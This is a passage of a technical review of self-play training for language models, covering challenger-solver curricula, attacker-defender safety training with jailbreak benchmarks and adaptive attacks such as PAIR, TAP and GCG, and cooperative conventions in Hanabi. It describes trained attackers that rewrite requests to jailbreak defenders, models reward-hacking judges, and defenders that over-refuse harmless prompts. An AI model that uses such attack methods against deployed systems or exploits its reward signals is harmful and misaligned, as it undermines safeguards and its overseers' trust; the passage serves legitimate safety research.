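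To look for the effect in practice, they reproduced R-Zero and tested every round's solver on questions from every round's challenger. If progress were steady, later challengers would write harder questions for any given solver, and later solvers would do better on any given set of questions. Neither pattern held. The fourth challenger's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder than the fourth's. Solvers averaged 44% accuracy on questions from their own round's challenger, with no trend towards 50%.

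The swings in difficulty are better evidence of instability than the 44%. R-Zero aims for 50% agreement among the solver's answers, and accuracy should be lower than agreement because the majority answer is sometimes wrong. But five or so rounds of a single reproduction cannot show whether the swings come from the theorem's mechanism or from chance differences between rounds.

DARC, their alternative, gives up co-evolution. It first trains the challenger to write questions about documents at three set levels of difficulty, measured with a fixed solver. It then freezes the questions and trains the solver on them, from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can read the source document supplies the answers by majority vote. The table shows average scores for two base models. Fan and colleagues took the results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero from earlier work. They ran SPICE themselves, a method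 that also uses documents but keeps training both roles.

| Method | 4B: mathematics | 4B: general | 8B: mathematics | 8B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3) | 53.1 | 27.9 | 63.3 | 33.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 59.8 | 30.8 | 66.4 | 35.9 |
| R-Zero | 61.1 | 32.2 | 67.6 | 36.3 |
| Ordinary text training on DARC's documents | 62.9 | 31.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| SPICE | 63.6 | 33.5 | 67.9 | 36.5 |
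| DARC | 66.7 | 34.1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |

DARC scores highest in every column, but the documents account for part of its lead. Training the 4B model just to predict their text produced a higher mathematics score than R-Zero. Against SPICE, a fairer comparison, DARC leads by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Training the challenger also added little. When Fan and colleagues replaced the trained challenger with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, the 4B solver's averages fell by only 1.2 and 1.4 points.

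### Which problems enter the training pool

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that researchers have paid too much attention to rewards and too little to which problems the solver trains on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on one of Absolute Zero's tasks, predicting the output of a Python program, and varied three things separately.

The first is the *data gate*, a filter between the challenger and the training pool. When it is on, a problem enters the pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response the system can parse as a problem gets in.

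The second is the solver's reward, which can depend on matching Python's actual output or only on agreement among the solver's own answers. In the agreement version, the solver answers each problem 16 times, and an answer given in k of the 16 attempts earns k/16, whether or not it is correct.

The third is the challenger's reward, which is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The system can measure success against Python's output or against the output the challenger claimed. Either way, the challenger earns the full reward of 1 for a problem the solver never solves. When both roles' rewards are based on Python's output, they add up to 1 on average for each problem, as in a zero-sum game.

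The table shows accuracy on test problems after training. The last column comes from a parallel experiment in an invented language with 15 operations, where every valid expression outputs exactly one integer.

| Challenger's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | about 14% | about 53% |
| true output | true output | on | 71% | 61% |
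| true output | agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| its own claim | agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| true output | true output | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| its own claim | true output | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| its own claim | agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate that kept out bad problems, and training collapsed in every run without it, whatever the rewards. Even a solver with no access to correct answers learned well as long as the gate was in place.

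The solvers collapsed in two ways, depending on how they were rewarded. Those rewarded for agreement converged on giving the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns the maximum reward, so training has no differences between attempts to learn from. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed because, without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance, side effects or how Python displays decimals, which made the "correct" answer meaningless. In the invented language, where such programs cannot be written, these solvers stayed near their starting level.

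The claim that no reward is enough without the gate needs a qualification, because rewarding correct answers prevented collapse in the invented language, but the solver learned little. With the gate on, the gains in that language were also modest, at 7 to 10 points. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, since the test had 150 expressions.

Pu and colleagues found that, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the challenger knew the true outputs than when it relied on its own claims. They call this surprising result the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*, and explain that a better-informed challenger writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus more easily.

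This explanation is hard to reconcile with their main result. The gate also restricts training to clean programs, yet with the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 67%. In the invented language, the run with the better-informed challenger ended at 38% and the other at 18%. The word "paradox" suggests the opposite, although Pu and colleagues claim only that a better-informed challenger speeds collapse. The finding rests on comparisons between single training curves, so it needs repeating.

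They also let a fixed share of the failed programs through the gate, using the version in which neither role sees the true output. With a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a leak of 20%, but dropped to 0.4% with a leak of 40%. Even then, the average score on a broader set of tests, which included easier and less closely related tasks, was slightly higher than before training, so that average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

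In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% without the leak. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start, so either a late leak is worse or runs differ a lot by chance.

Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stops improving. In the strict run with agreement rewards, less than 1% of the challenger's proposals were entering the pool by the end. When both roles used true outputs, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then improved slowly on stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of new problems to a second filter, which admits only problems of suitable difficulty. That filter may also explain why a challenger with a purely hostile reward did no harm, so the stability may not come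 from the validity gate alone.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

A problem can pass every check and still be useless or too similar to earlier ones. R-Zero's penalty for repetition is weak. It measures how many word sequences two questions share, so questions that require the same method but are worded differently count as different. It also compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can return to the previous round's questions without penalty. Two papers from 2026 address the loss of variety directly: *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, by Jacob Dineen and colleagues, and *R-Diverse*, by Gengsheng Li and colleagues, which uses the term "diversity illusion" for the problem in its subtitle.

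Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, measured how the problems deteriorate over a long run and tried to prevent it. They work with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and start from a 7B model already trained for such proofs. The goal is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. For each unsolved one, the challenger writes a simpler, related problem. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, scores how relevant the new problem is and how cleanly it is stated. The challenger's reward is

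(1 − s) × guide's score

The challenger earns nothing if none of the solver's attempts succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The solver and challenger have separate weights and both learn, while the guide is frozen.

Without the guide, the challenger began to write long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". The share of such problems rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver solved more of these problems than of the guided ones, so its solve rate alone would not have shown that they helped it less with the original set.

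Bailey and colleagues ran the full method for about 200 rounds. By 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7B model had solved more of the target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solves with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the 7B model, whose attempts average about 1,900 per target problem, counting those spent on the extra problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set is a better baseline, and curves fitted to both runs predict that self-play would eventually solve 7% more problems than it would.

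The other versions show where the gain came from:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.1% of targets solved in the long run (fitted) |
| No guide | 65.5% (fitted) |
| Challenger frozen | better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than no guide |
| No guide, and the challenger does not see unsolved problems | no better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Showing the challenger what the solver still needed to learn therefore mattered more than the guide did. The guide's advantage was 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1 points by which the fitted estimates vary. The frozen challenger failed because the solver soon mastered every problem the challenger produced. This is direct evidence for letting the challenger learn, and it shows that a challenger can still be useful after its problems have become ugly.

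The solver's learning rule can also leave the challenger without reward. With a popular alternative rule, the solver stopped varying its proofs, so it either always solved a problem or never did, and the challenger gets no reward in either case. This has the same effect as disengagement, even though neither side is ahead overall. Self-play then did no better than that learning rule alone.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) avoids training a challenger by sampling from a frozen one selectively. If the frozen model produces problem x with probability π₀(x), and r(x) measures how challenging x is for the current solver, the method aims to draw problems in proportion to

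π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

With β = 0.5, the odds of selecting a problem with r = 1 over one with r = 0 rise about sevenfold. The same formula gives the best policy for a challenger that is penalized with strength β for departing from the frozen model, so selection can replace a stage of training. But selection cannot supply problems that the frozen model almost never writes, and Bailey and colleagues' frozen challenger ran out of useful problems.

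### Small models and checkable answers

These experiments all used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and their results differ on whether larger models gain more. Absolute Zero's gains increased with size among the Qwen2.5 coder models. But in Fan and colleagues' table, Absolute Zero raised mathematics scores by 6.7 points on the 4B model and 3.1 on the 8B model, while R-Zero raised them by 8.0 and 4.3. The 8B model started from a higher score, which left less to gain. A more capable challenger might write better problems, but it might also be more likely to discover the strategies that Wei and colleagues describe.

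The most stable results come from Python, software tests and Lean, where a program can reject a bad problem or a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that checking the problem may matter more than checking the answer, since agreement among answers was an adequate reward when problems were strictly filtered. This helps little with questions in ordinary language, because no program can run such a question twice to see whether it has one definite answer. R-Zero has no such check, and DARC uses a language model to judge whether a question fits its source document.

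*J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge, to the challenger and the solver. A judge can score essays and advice, which running Python code cannot. But when a judge's scores decide the rewards, a solver can be rewarded for bad answers that the judge overrates. A challenger that gets more reward when the solver scores badly can also benefit when the judge underrates good answers.

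## Attacker and defender models: zero-sum, non-zero-sum and cooperative versions

Since 2025, several groups have taught language models to withstand harmful requests by training them alongside an attacker or an adviser. The groups use many of the same base models and tests but reward their agents differently, so their results are the closest available to a direct comparison of payoff structures.

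A defender can fail by giving a harmful answer or by refusing a harmless request that looks suspicious. The attacker receives a *seed*, a plainly worded request labelled harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to cause one of these failures. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is better. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN ("Do Anything Now") are common sets of test prompts designed to get around safety training. A model that refuses everything would score zero on all three, so the attack success rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that the model answers.

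### One model in both roles

To build Self-RedTeam, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to attack and defend. Prompted as the attacker, it rewrites a seed. Prompted as the defender, it responds to the result. Each role reasons in private first, and the other role sees only the finished text. If r is the score of the defender's response, between −1 and 1, the objective is

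min over attacker policies of [max over defender policies of the average of r]

In practice, a classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. One part of the defender's reward depends on harm and the other on refusing the right prompts. The attacker receives the negative of both. The table shows the defender's reward if each part is worth one point:

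| Prompt | Response | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | safe answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Half the seeds are harmless because an attacker that sent only harmful prompts would teach the defender to refuse everything.

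### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the idealised game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof uses the minimax guarantee, with refusal as the safe fallback. If the defender gave an unsafe response, worth −1, to some prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender would score at most −1 at equilibrium. But a defender that refused everything would score at least zero against the equilibrium attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

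The proof assumes that a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, scores zero and that every unsafe response scores below zero. The second assumption fails with the equal weights in the table, because a harmful answer to a harmless prompt also scores zero. Doubling the weight on harm would fix this by lowering that answer's score to −1, and would raise the score for refusing a harmless prompt to 1.

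The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the theorem then limits only the average score. Suppose the value of the game is 0.5, and the defender answers a certain prompt excellently (a score of 1) 80% of the time and unsafely (−1) 20% of the time. The average is 0.6, so the attacker has no reason to send this prompt. The defender therefore loses nothing by sometimes answering it unsafely, and the two policies can still be in equilibrium.

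*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter solution, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*. The defender sees the prompt before it responds, and this equilibrium requires its response to be the best available for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If refusing scores zero or more, a response that scores below zero is never the best available, so the defender never gives it.

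This stronger argument doesn't depend on the attacker's payoff, so it holds whether or not the game is exactly zero-sum. The case for opposed payoffs must therefore rest on training, where the attacker's reward influences which prompts the defender practises on. Neither theorem implies that this practice will make the defender safe on other prompts. Both also define safety by the judge's score, so neither guarantees safety when the judge is wrong.

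Self-RedTeam's rewards are not exactly zero-sum, because both roles earn a bonus for the correct format and the attacker earns another for preserving the seed's harmful or harmless intent. When the two roles' rewards are added, the opposed parts cancel and the bonuses remain, so both roles can gain at once. Liu and colleagues reinterpret the bonuses as approximations to rules about which policies are allowed. The game under those rules is zero-sum, and the solution of the actual game approaches its solution as the penalties for breaking the rules grow. However, the guarantee then covers only attackers that follow the rules, and real attackers don't have to follow them.

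Using the same weights for the attacker and defender creates another mismatch between the theory and the method. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, but an update to a shared model changes both roles.

### Self-play against one-sided training

Training an attacker against a frozen defender produced a narrow range of attacks. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 categories, 86.3% fell into one. With self-play, no category held more than 30%. The attacker trained alone also increasingly changed the meaning of its seeds, and its prompts kept the original intent only about 60% of the time. These results support training the defender too, because a defender that learns makes overused attacks stop working.

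The evidence on defenders is more mixed. The next table shows attack success rates, in percent, against a defender trained through self-play and one trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both had extra training on ordinary conversations to preserve their general chat ability.

| Base model | WildJailbreak: fixed prompts | WildJailbreak: self-play | DAN: fixed prompts | DAN: self-play |
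|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Self-play did better than training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak with all five models, but slightly worse on DAN with four of them. The training seeds were plain requests from WildJailbreak's collection, so that test is probably the closest to what the defender trained on. Without the extra conversation training, self-play had a clearer advantage on other tests too. On DAN, for example, attacks on the 14B model succeeded 4.0% of the time after self-play and 12.2% after training on fixed prompts. But the self-play model's win rate against GPT-4o in a general chat test fell from 36.9% before training to 21.0%, compared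 with 38.1% when conversation training was included.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an attacker that learns. Self-play added rewritten prompts to the training set, which gave the defender 50% more examples. Without the conversation training, self-play also took 44% to 48% longer. A frozen attacker that still rewrote prompts would have been a better control.

Private reasoning affected the models differently. Without it, the Llama model answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 93.6% for the full method. On the 14B Qwen model, attacks succeeded less often against a version without private reasoning or conversation training than against the full method on all three tests. That version did nearly as well on the chat test and answered 94.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 96.9% for the full method.

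### Swapping goals instead of negating rewards

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Anselm Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. That seems too strong, since Self-RedTeam used one model for both roles and it became safer on most tests. However, those tests may not show what the model would do if someone prompted it to attack.

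For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two responses to each. Another language model judges them in pairwise comparisons. The defender should comply on harmless seeds and *deflect* on harmful ones, offering safe, related information instead of a flat refusal. The attacker tries to get compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on harmless ones. A prompt that changes the meaning of its seed loses to one that preserves it.

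The simpler choice would have been to negate the defender's reward, but the attacker could then succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. The following example uses invented scores for three responses to a harmful request:

| Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
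| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With negation, the attacker earns as much from gibberish as from the harmful answer, but with swapped goals it earns no more from gibberish than from a failed attack. In the swapped version, the two players' rewards add up to 1 for either readable response and to 0 for gibberish, so their only shared interest in this simplified case is avoiding gibberish. AdvGame is therefore closer to zero-sum than the label "non-zero-sum" suggests.

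The problem comes from negating this particular score, and other zero-sum rewards may not have it. If the attacker earned 1 for a harmful answer and the defender earned the negative of that, gibberish would count as a successful defence. Self-RedTeam's classifier detects only harm and refusal, so it would probably classify gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt as a safe answer, which is the attacker's worst result.

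Paulus and colleagues expect negated rewards to produce a less robust defender, but they did not test this by negating the rewards in AdvGame and keeping everything else the same. Training also applies a KL penalty to each model for diverging from its starting point, and this penalty already discourages gibberish.

### Payoffs, judges and averaged weights

AdvGame also has versions with different learning rules. The main version uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. It generates the responses using a running average of each model's weights, indicated by "MD" in the version's name. A second version uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses, scores each one and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent,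 that Paulus and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD with a point-wise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

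AdvGame-GRPO is the version most like Self-RedTeam. It lowers attack success by a further 2, 19 and 5 points on the three tests, but it changes the payoffs, splits the shared model in two and uses a different judge. These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from changing the payoffs.

Moving from AdvGame-GRPO to AdvGame-DPO-MD lowers attack success by another 10, 14 and 21 points without changing the players' goals. The last three rows show what produces this gain. Replacing the judge that compares two responses with a point-wise judge, which scores each response separately, raises attack success by 9 to 22 points. Removing the averaged weights raises attack success by 15 to 41 points.

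Using a fixed attacker worsens results much less, by 0.4 points on HarmBench, 8.1 on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN. This attacker learns the required format and still rewrites prompts, but it does not learn to make its attacks succeed. Self-RedTeam's experiments lack this control. The result agrees with evidence from other domains that a counterpart that keeps learning usually helps, but here the judge and the averaging matter more.

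Drawing responses from averaged weights does not work for every training method. When AdvGame-GRPO did this, attack success rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN. On both tests, the defender was less safe than before training. GRPO seems to need responses from the current model, whereas DPO can learn from responses generated by a slightly different one.

Both players earned higher training rewards with the point-wise judge, but the resulting defender was less safe and less useful. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes. They chose comparisons because language models are better at picking the stronger of two responses than at giving consistent scores.

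Fixed test prompts are also weak evidence of how a defender will perform against an opponent that adapts to it. Paulus and colleagues ran three automated attacks that search for prompts against the particular model under test, which comes closer to measuring exploitability. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, write readable prompts. They succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam's. The third, GCG, can produce unreadable strings. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame, whose training is aimed at readable attacks, and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam.

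The trained attacker may be useful for testing other models. Given ten tries per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and 11.3% against the defender trained alongside it.

### Different results on Llama

The methods rank differently with Llama-3.1-8B. Paulus and colleagues used a version without safety training as the attacker, because the ordinary model refused to write attacks. The fifth column below shows how often each defender answered harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and the last column shows its score on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Higher is better in both.

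| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 45.6 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

Self-RedTeam does better than AdvGame-DPO-MD on DAN and answers slightly more harmless prompts. AdvGame-GRPO has the lowest attack success on every test, but it fails to answer more than half of the harmless prompts. AdvGame-DPO-MD's clearest advantage here is chat quality, where it beats even the original model.

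With Qwen, AdvGame-DPO-MD still answered 94.4% of these harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to find many harmless prompts that the defender would wrongly refuse, so the defender had little practice at answering them. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap, with 98.4% for Qwen and 72.8% for Llama, which fits this explanation.

A defence can also do well on DAN without an attacker model. Circuit breakers, which retrain a model's internal representations, held the success rate of DAN attacks to 1.0% on the closely related Llama-3-8B. Their results on HarmBench (7.3%) and WildJailbreak (6.9%) were about the same as AdvGame-DPO-MD's. But the model answered only 48.4% of the harmless prompts and scored 22.1 on ArenaHard.

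The two groups disagree about how well Self-RedTeam works. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues tested weights supplied by Liu's team and found 36.3% both before and after training. The two papers report different attack success rates on WildJailbreak even for the untrained model, 86.4% and 69.6%. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge harm and changed the standard evaluation, which may explain some of the difference. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and the test have the same names.

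### Separate models with opposed rewards

MAGIC uses a combination that neither Self-RedTeam nor AdvGame tests: separate models with almost exactly opposed rewards. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing the right requests, much as in Self-RedTeam. The attacker earns

−(defender's reward) + format reward

Wen and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender because their opposed goals would produce conflicting updates to a single set of weights. The two models take turns learning with GRPO. In the defender's turn, the frozen attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender generates several responses. In the attacker's turn, the attacker generates several prompts, and the frozen defender stands in for the ideal defender of the subgame perfect equilibrium.

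Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC, without losing helpfulness, defends better than the original models, Self-RedTeam and two defences that work only while the model is answering. If so, nearly opposed rewards can work well with separate models, and some of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam may come from separating the models rather than from swapping their goals. But MAGIC also uses a different judge and learning rule, and its attacker is first trained on worked examples of rewritten prompts, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write them.

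MAGIC also gives private reasoning only to the attacker. Wen and colleagues found that requiring the defender to reason privately reduced its general ability, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that private reasoning kept Llama from refusing too much.

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also sets the players' main rewards against each other. The defender does well whenever an attack fails, so it could in principle respond with unreadable text. Bullwinkel and colleagues discourage one version of this by giving the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its response to an English request are non-Latin.

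The attacker trains alone at first, as a precaution against disengagement. It learns to write single prompts and then to hold conversations, in which it sees each of the defender's replies before writing its next message. Each message gets its own reward, so a useful message can get credit even if the conversation later fails.

When several rewards are simply added together, the one that varies most can largely determine how responses rank. If one reward ranges from 0 to 1 and another only from 0.45 to 0.55, a response's rank would depend almost entirely on the first. AdvGRPO first divides each reward's deviation from its average by that reward's own spread, which puts the rewards on the same scale, and then takes a weighted sum.

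Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders reached competitive safety while preserving general ability. AdvGame-GRPO's unstable training is therefore weak evidence against GRPO. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings and rewards might have improved the training.

But the attacks became less varied as AdvGRPO trained, which may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Two recent techniques for preserving randomness under GRPO did not solve the problem. In Self-RedTeam, attacks stayed varied when the defender was also learning but became less varied when it was frozen. AdvGRPO's results suggest that training the defender is not enough to keep attacks varied, and that the learning rule also matters.

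### Cooperation with a feedback model

WaltzRL, which Jingyu Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the attacker with an adviser. One model drafts an answer to the user. If the draft is unsafe or refuses needlessly, the adviser suggests improvements and the first model revises it. Both models learn, and the adviser's reward depends on how much its feedback improves the answer.

WaltzRL is cooperative, since both models benefit from a good revision. It is not a common-payoff game, though, because an excellent first draft leaves the adviser nothing to improve.

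Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and that the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Improving both is notable because the attacker-defender methods often made a model safer but also made it answer fewer harmless prompts.

However, WaltzRL keeps the adviser running after training, while Self-RedTeam and AdvGame deploy the defender alone. WaltzRL's results therefore describe two models working together, with a chance to revise the response. A cooperative pair also trains without an opponent searching for its weaknesses, and low attack success on a fixed set of prompts does not show how well the pair would resist an attacker that adapts to both models.

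## When the agents share interests: conventions, cooperation and collusion

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so agents that learn them in separate training runs are still in equilibrium when they play each other. In games that aren't zero-sum, this guarantee no longer holds, and an agent's results depend heavily on which partners it learned with.

### How separate runs settle on different conventions

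Take the coin game in which both players win a penny if the coins match and lose one if they differ. As before, let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are the players' probabilities of heads. Both players now want to raise xy, so the simultaneous gradient step becomes

x ← x + ηy  and  y ← y + ηx

Each step multiplies x + y by 1 + η and x − y by 1 − η, so the players become more alike and move together towards one of the two conventions instead of circling. The initial sign of x + y determines which one. With η = 0.1, if the players start at x = 0.03 and y = −0.01, both show heads every time after about 48 steps, and if both starting signs are reversed, they show tails.

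If the starting points are random, about half of all runs end in heads and half in tails. In *cross-play*, where each agent plays with a partner from another run, the coins match only half the time and the average score is zero, the same as if both players tossed their coins. Self-play scores don't show this problem, because every pair scores a perfect 1 when its own two agents play together.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because matching on any of the other nine scores more. But those nine look identical, so strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both instead choose the 0.9 lever, which they can tell apart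 from the rest, they score 0.9.

*Other-Play* trains agents to find such choices. It maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over the game's symmetries φ

where J is the pair's expected reward and each symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. In practice, the program shuffles the labels separately for each player in every game, so an arbitrary convention stops working during training.

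### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to lay out cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Agents can easily turn these hints into a private code. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, agents used a hint about the fifth colour to mean that the partner should discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

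Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong existing method. They also tried an extra task in which agents predict whether each of their own cards is playable. The table shows average scores for 12 agents of each kind, which differed in network design and random seed.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
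| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it ties an agent's choices to facts about the cards.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so scoring well in cross-play does not ensure scoring well with people.

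Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and the shuffling doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's method trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if the partner had not chosen them by any convention. Its simplest version scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, which nearly closed the gap, but its self-play score was more than three points lower than Other-Play's.

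### Randomness as a cure for private codes

A much simpler method now does better in Hanabi. Suppose an entropy bonus of strength α pulls both players of the coin game towards random play. Near the centre, the update is

x ← x + η(y − αx)  and  y ← y + η(x − αy)

Each step now multiplies x + y by 1 + η(1 − α). A convention still develops if α is below 1, but if α is above 1, every run returns to the same policy, a fair coin toss.

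*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for cooperative games with hidden information. When entropy regularization is above some threshold, learning converges to a single policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetrical options alike. The proof assumes that the policy changes continuously during learning and has a separate table entry for every situation. Forkel and colleagues withdrew a stronger claim about learning in discrete steps after finding a mistake in its proof.

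They tested the idea on neural networks by training them with an ordinary policy gradient method and then having each agent always take its most probable action. The table compares an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
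| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Each figure comes from only four or five runs, but the differences in cross-play are very large. The best earlier two-player result, from a specialised method, was 24.30. A low default setting may have made ordinary methods look worse than they are, as in Rudolph and colleagues' zero-sum games.

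Forkel and colleagues illustrate a limit of high entropy with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players get a reward of 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp, show Bob the animal for a deduction from the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. Lamp codes earn 10 in self-play but average zero between agents trained separately, because half of all pairs use opposite codes. Showing the animal works with any partner. If the deduction is 3, the pair earns 7, and high-entropy training finds this solution.

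If showing the animal costs 8, it still earns 2 when Bob then guesses correctly, but high-entropy training leads Alice to end the game instead, because Bob acts partly at random during training. If he guesses correctly with probability r after seeing the animal, showing it earns 20r − 18 on average, which is more than the 1 she gets for ending the game only when r is above 95%. At the lower cost, the threshold is 70%. The same difficulty appeared in the card game Yokai, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once the entropy bonus was too high for the agents to learn anything useful.

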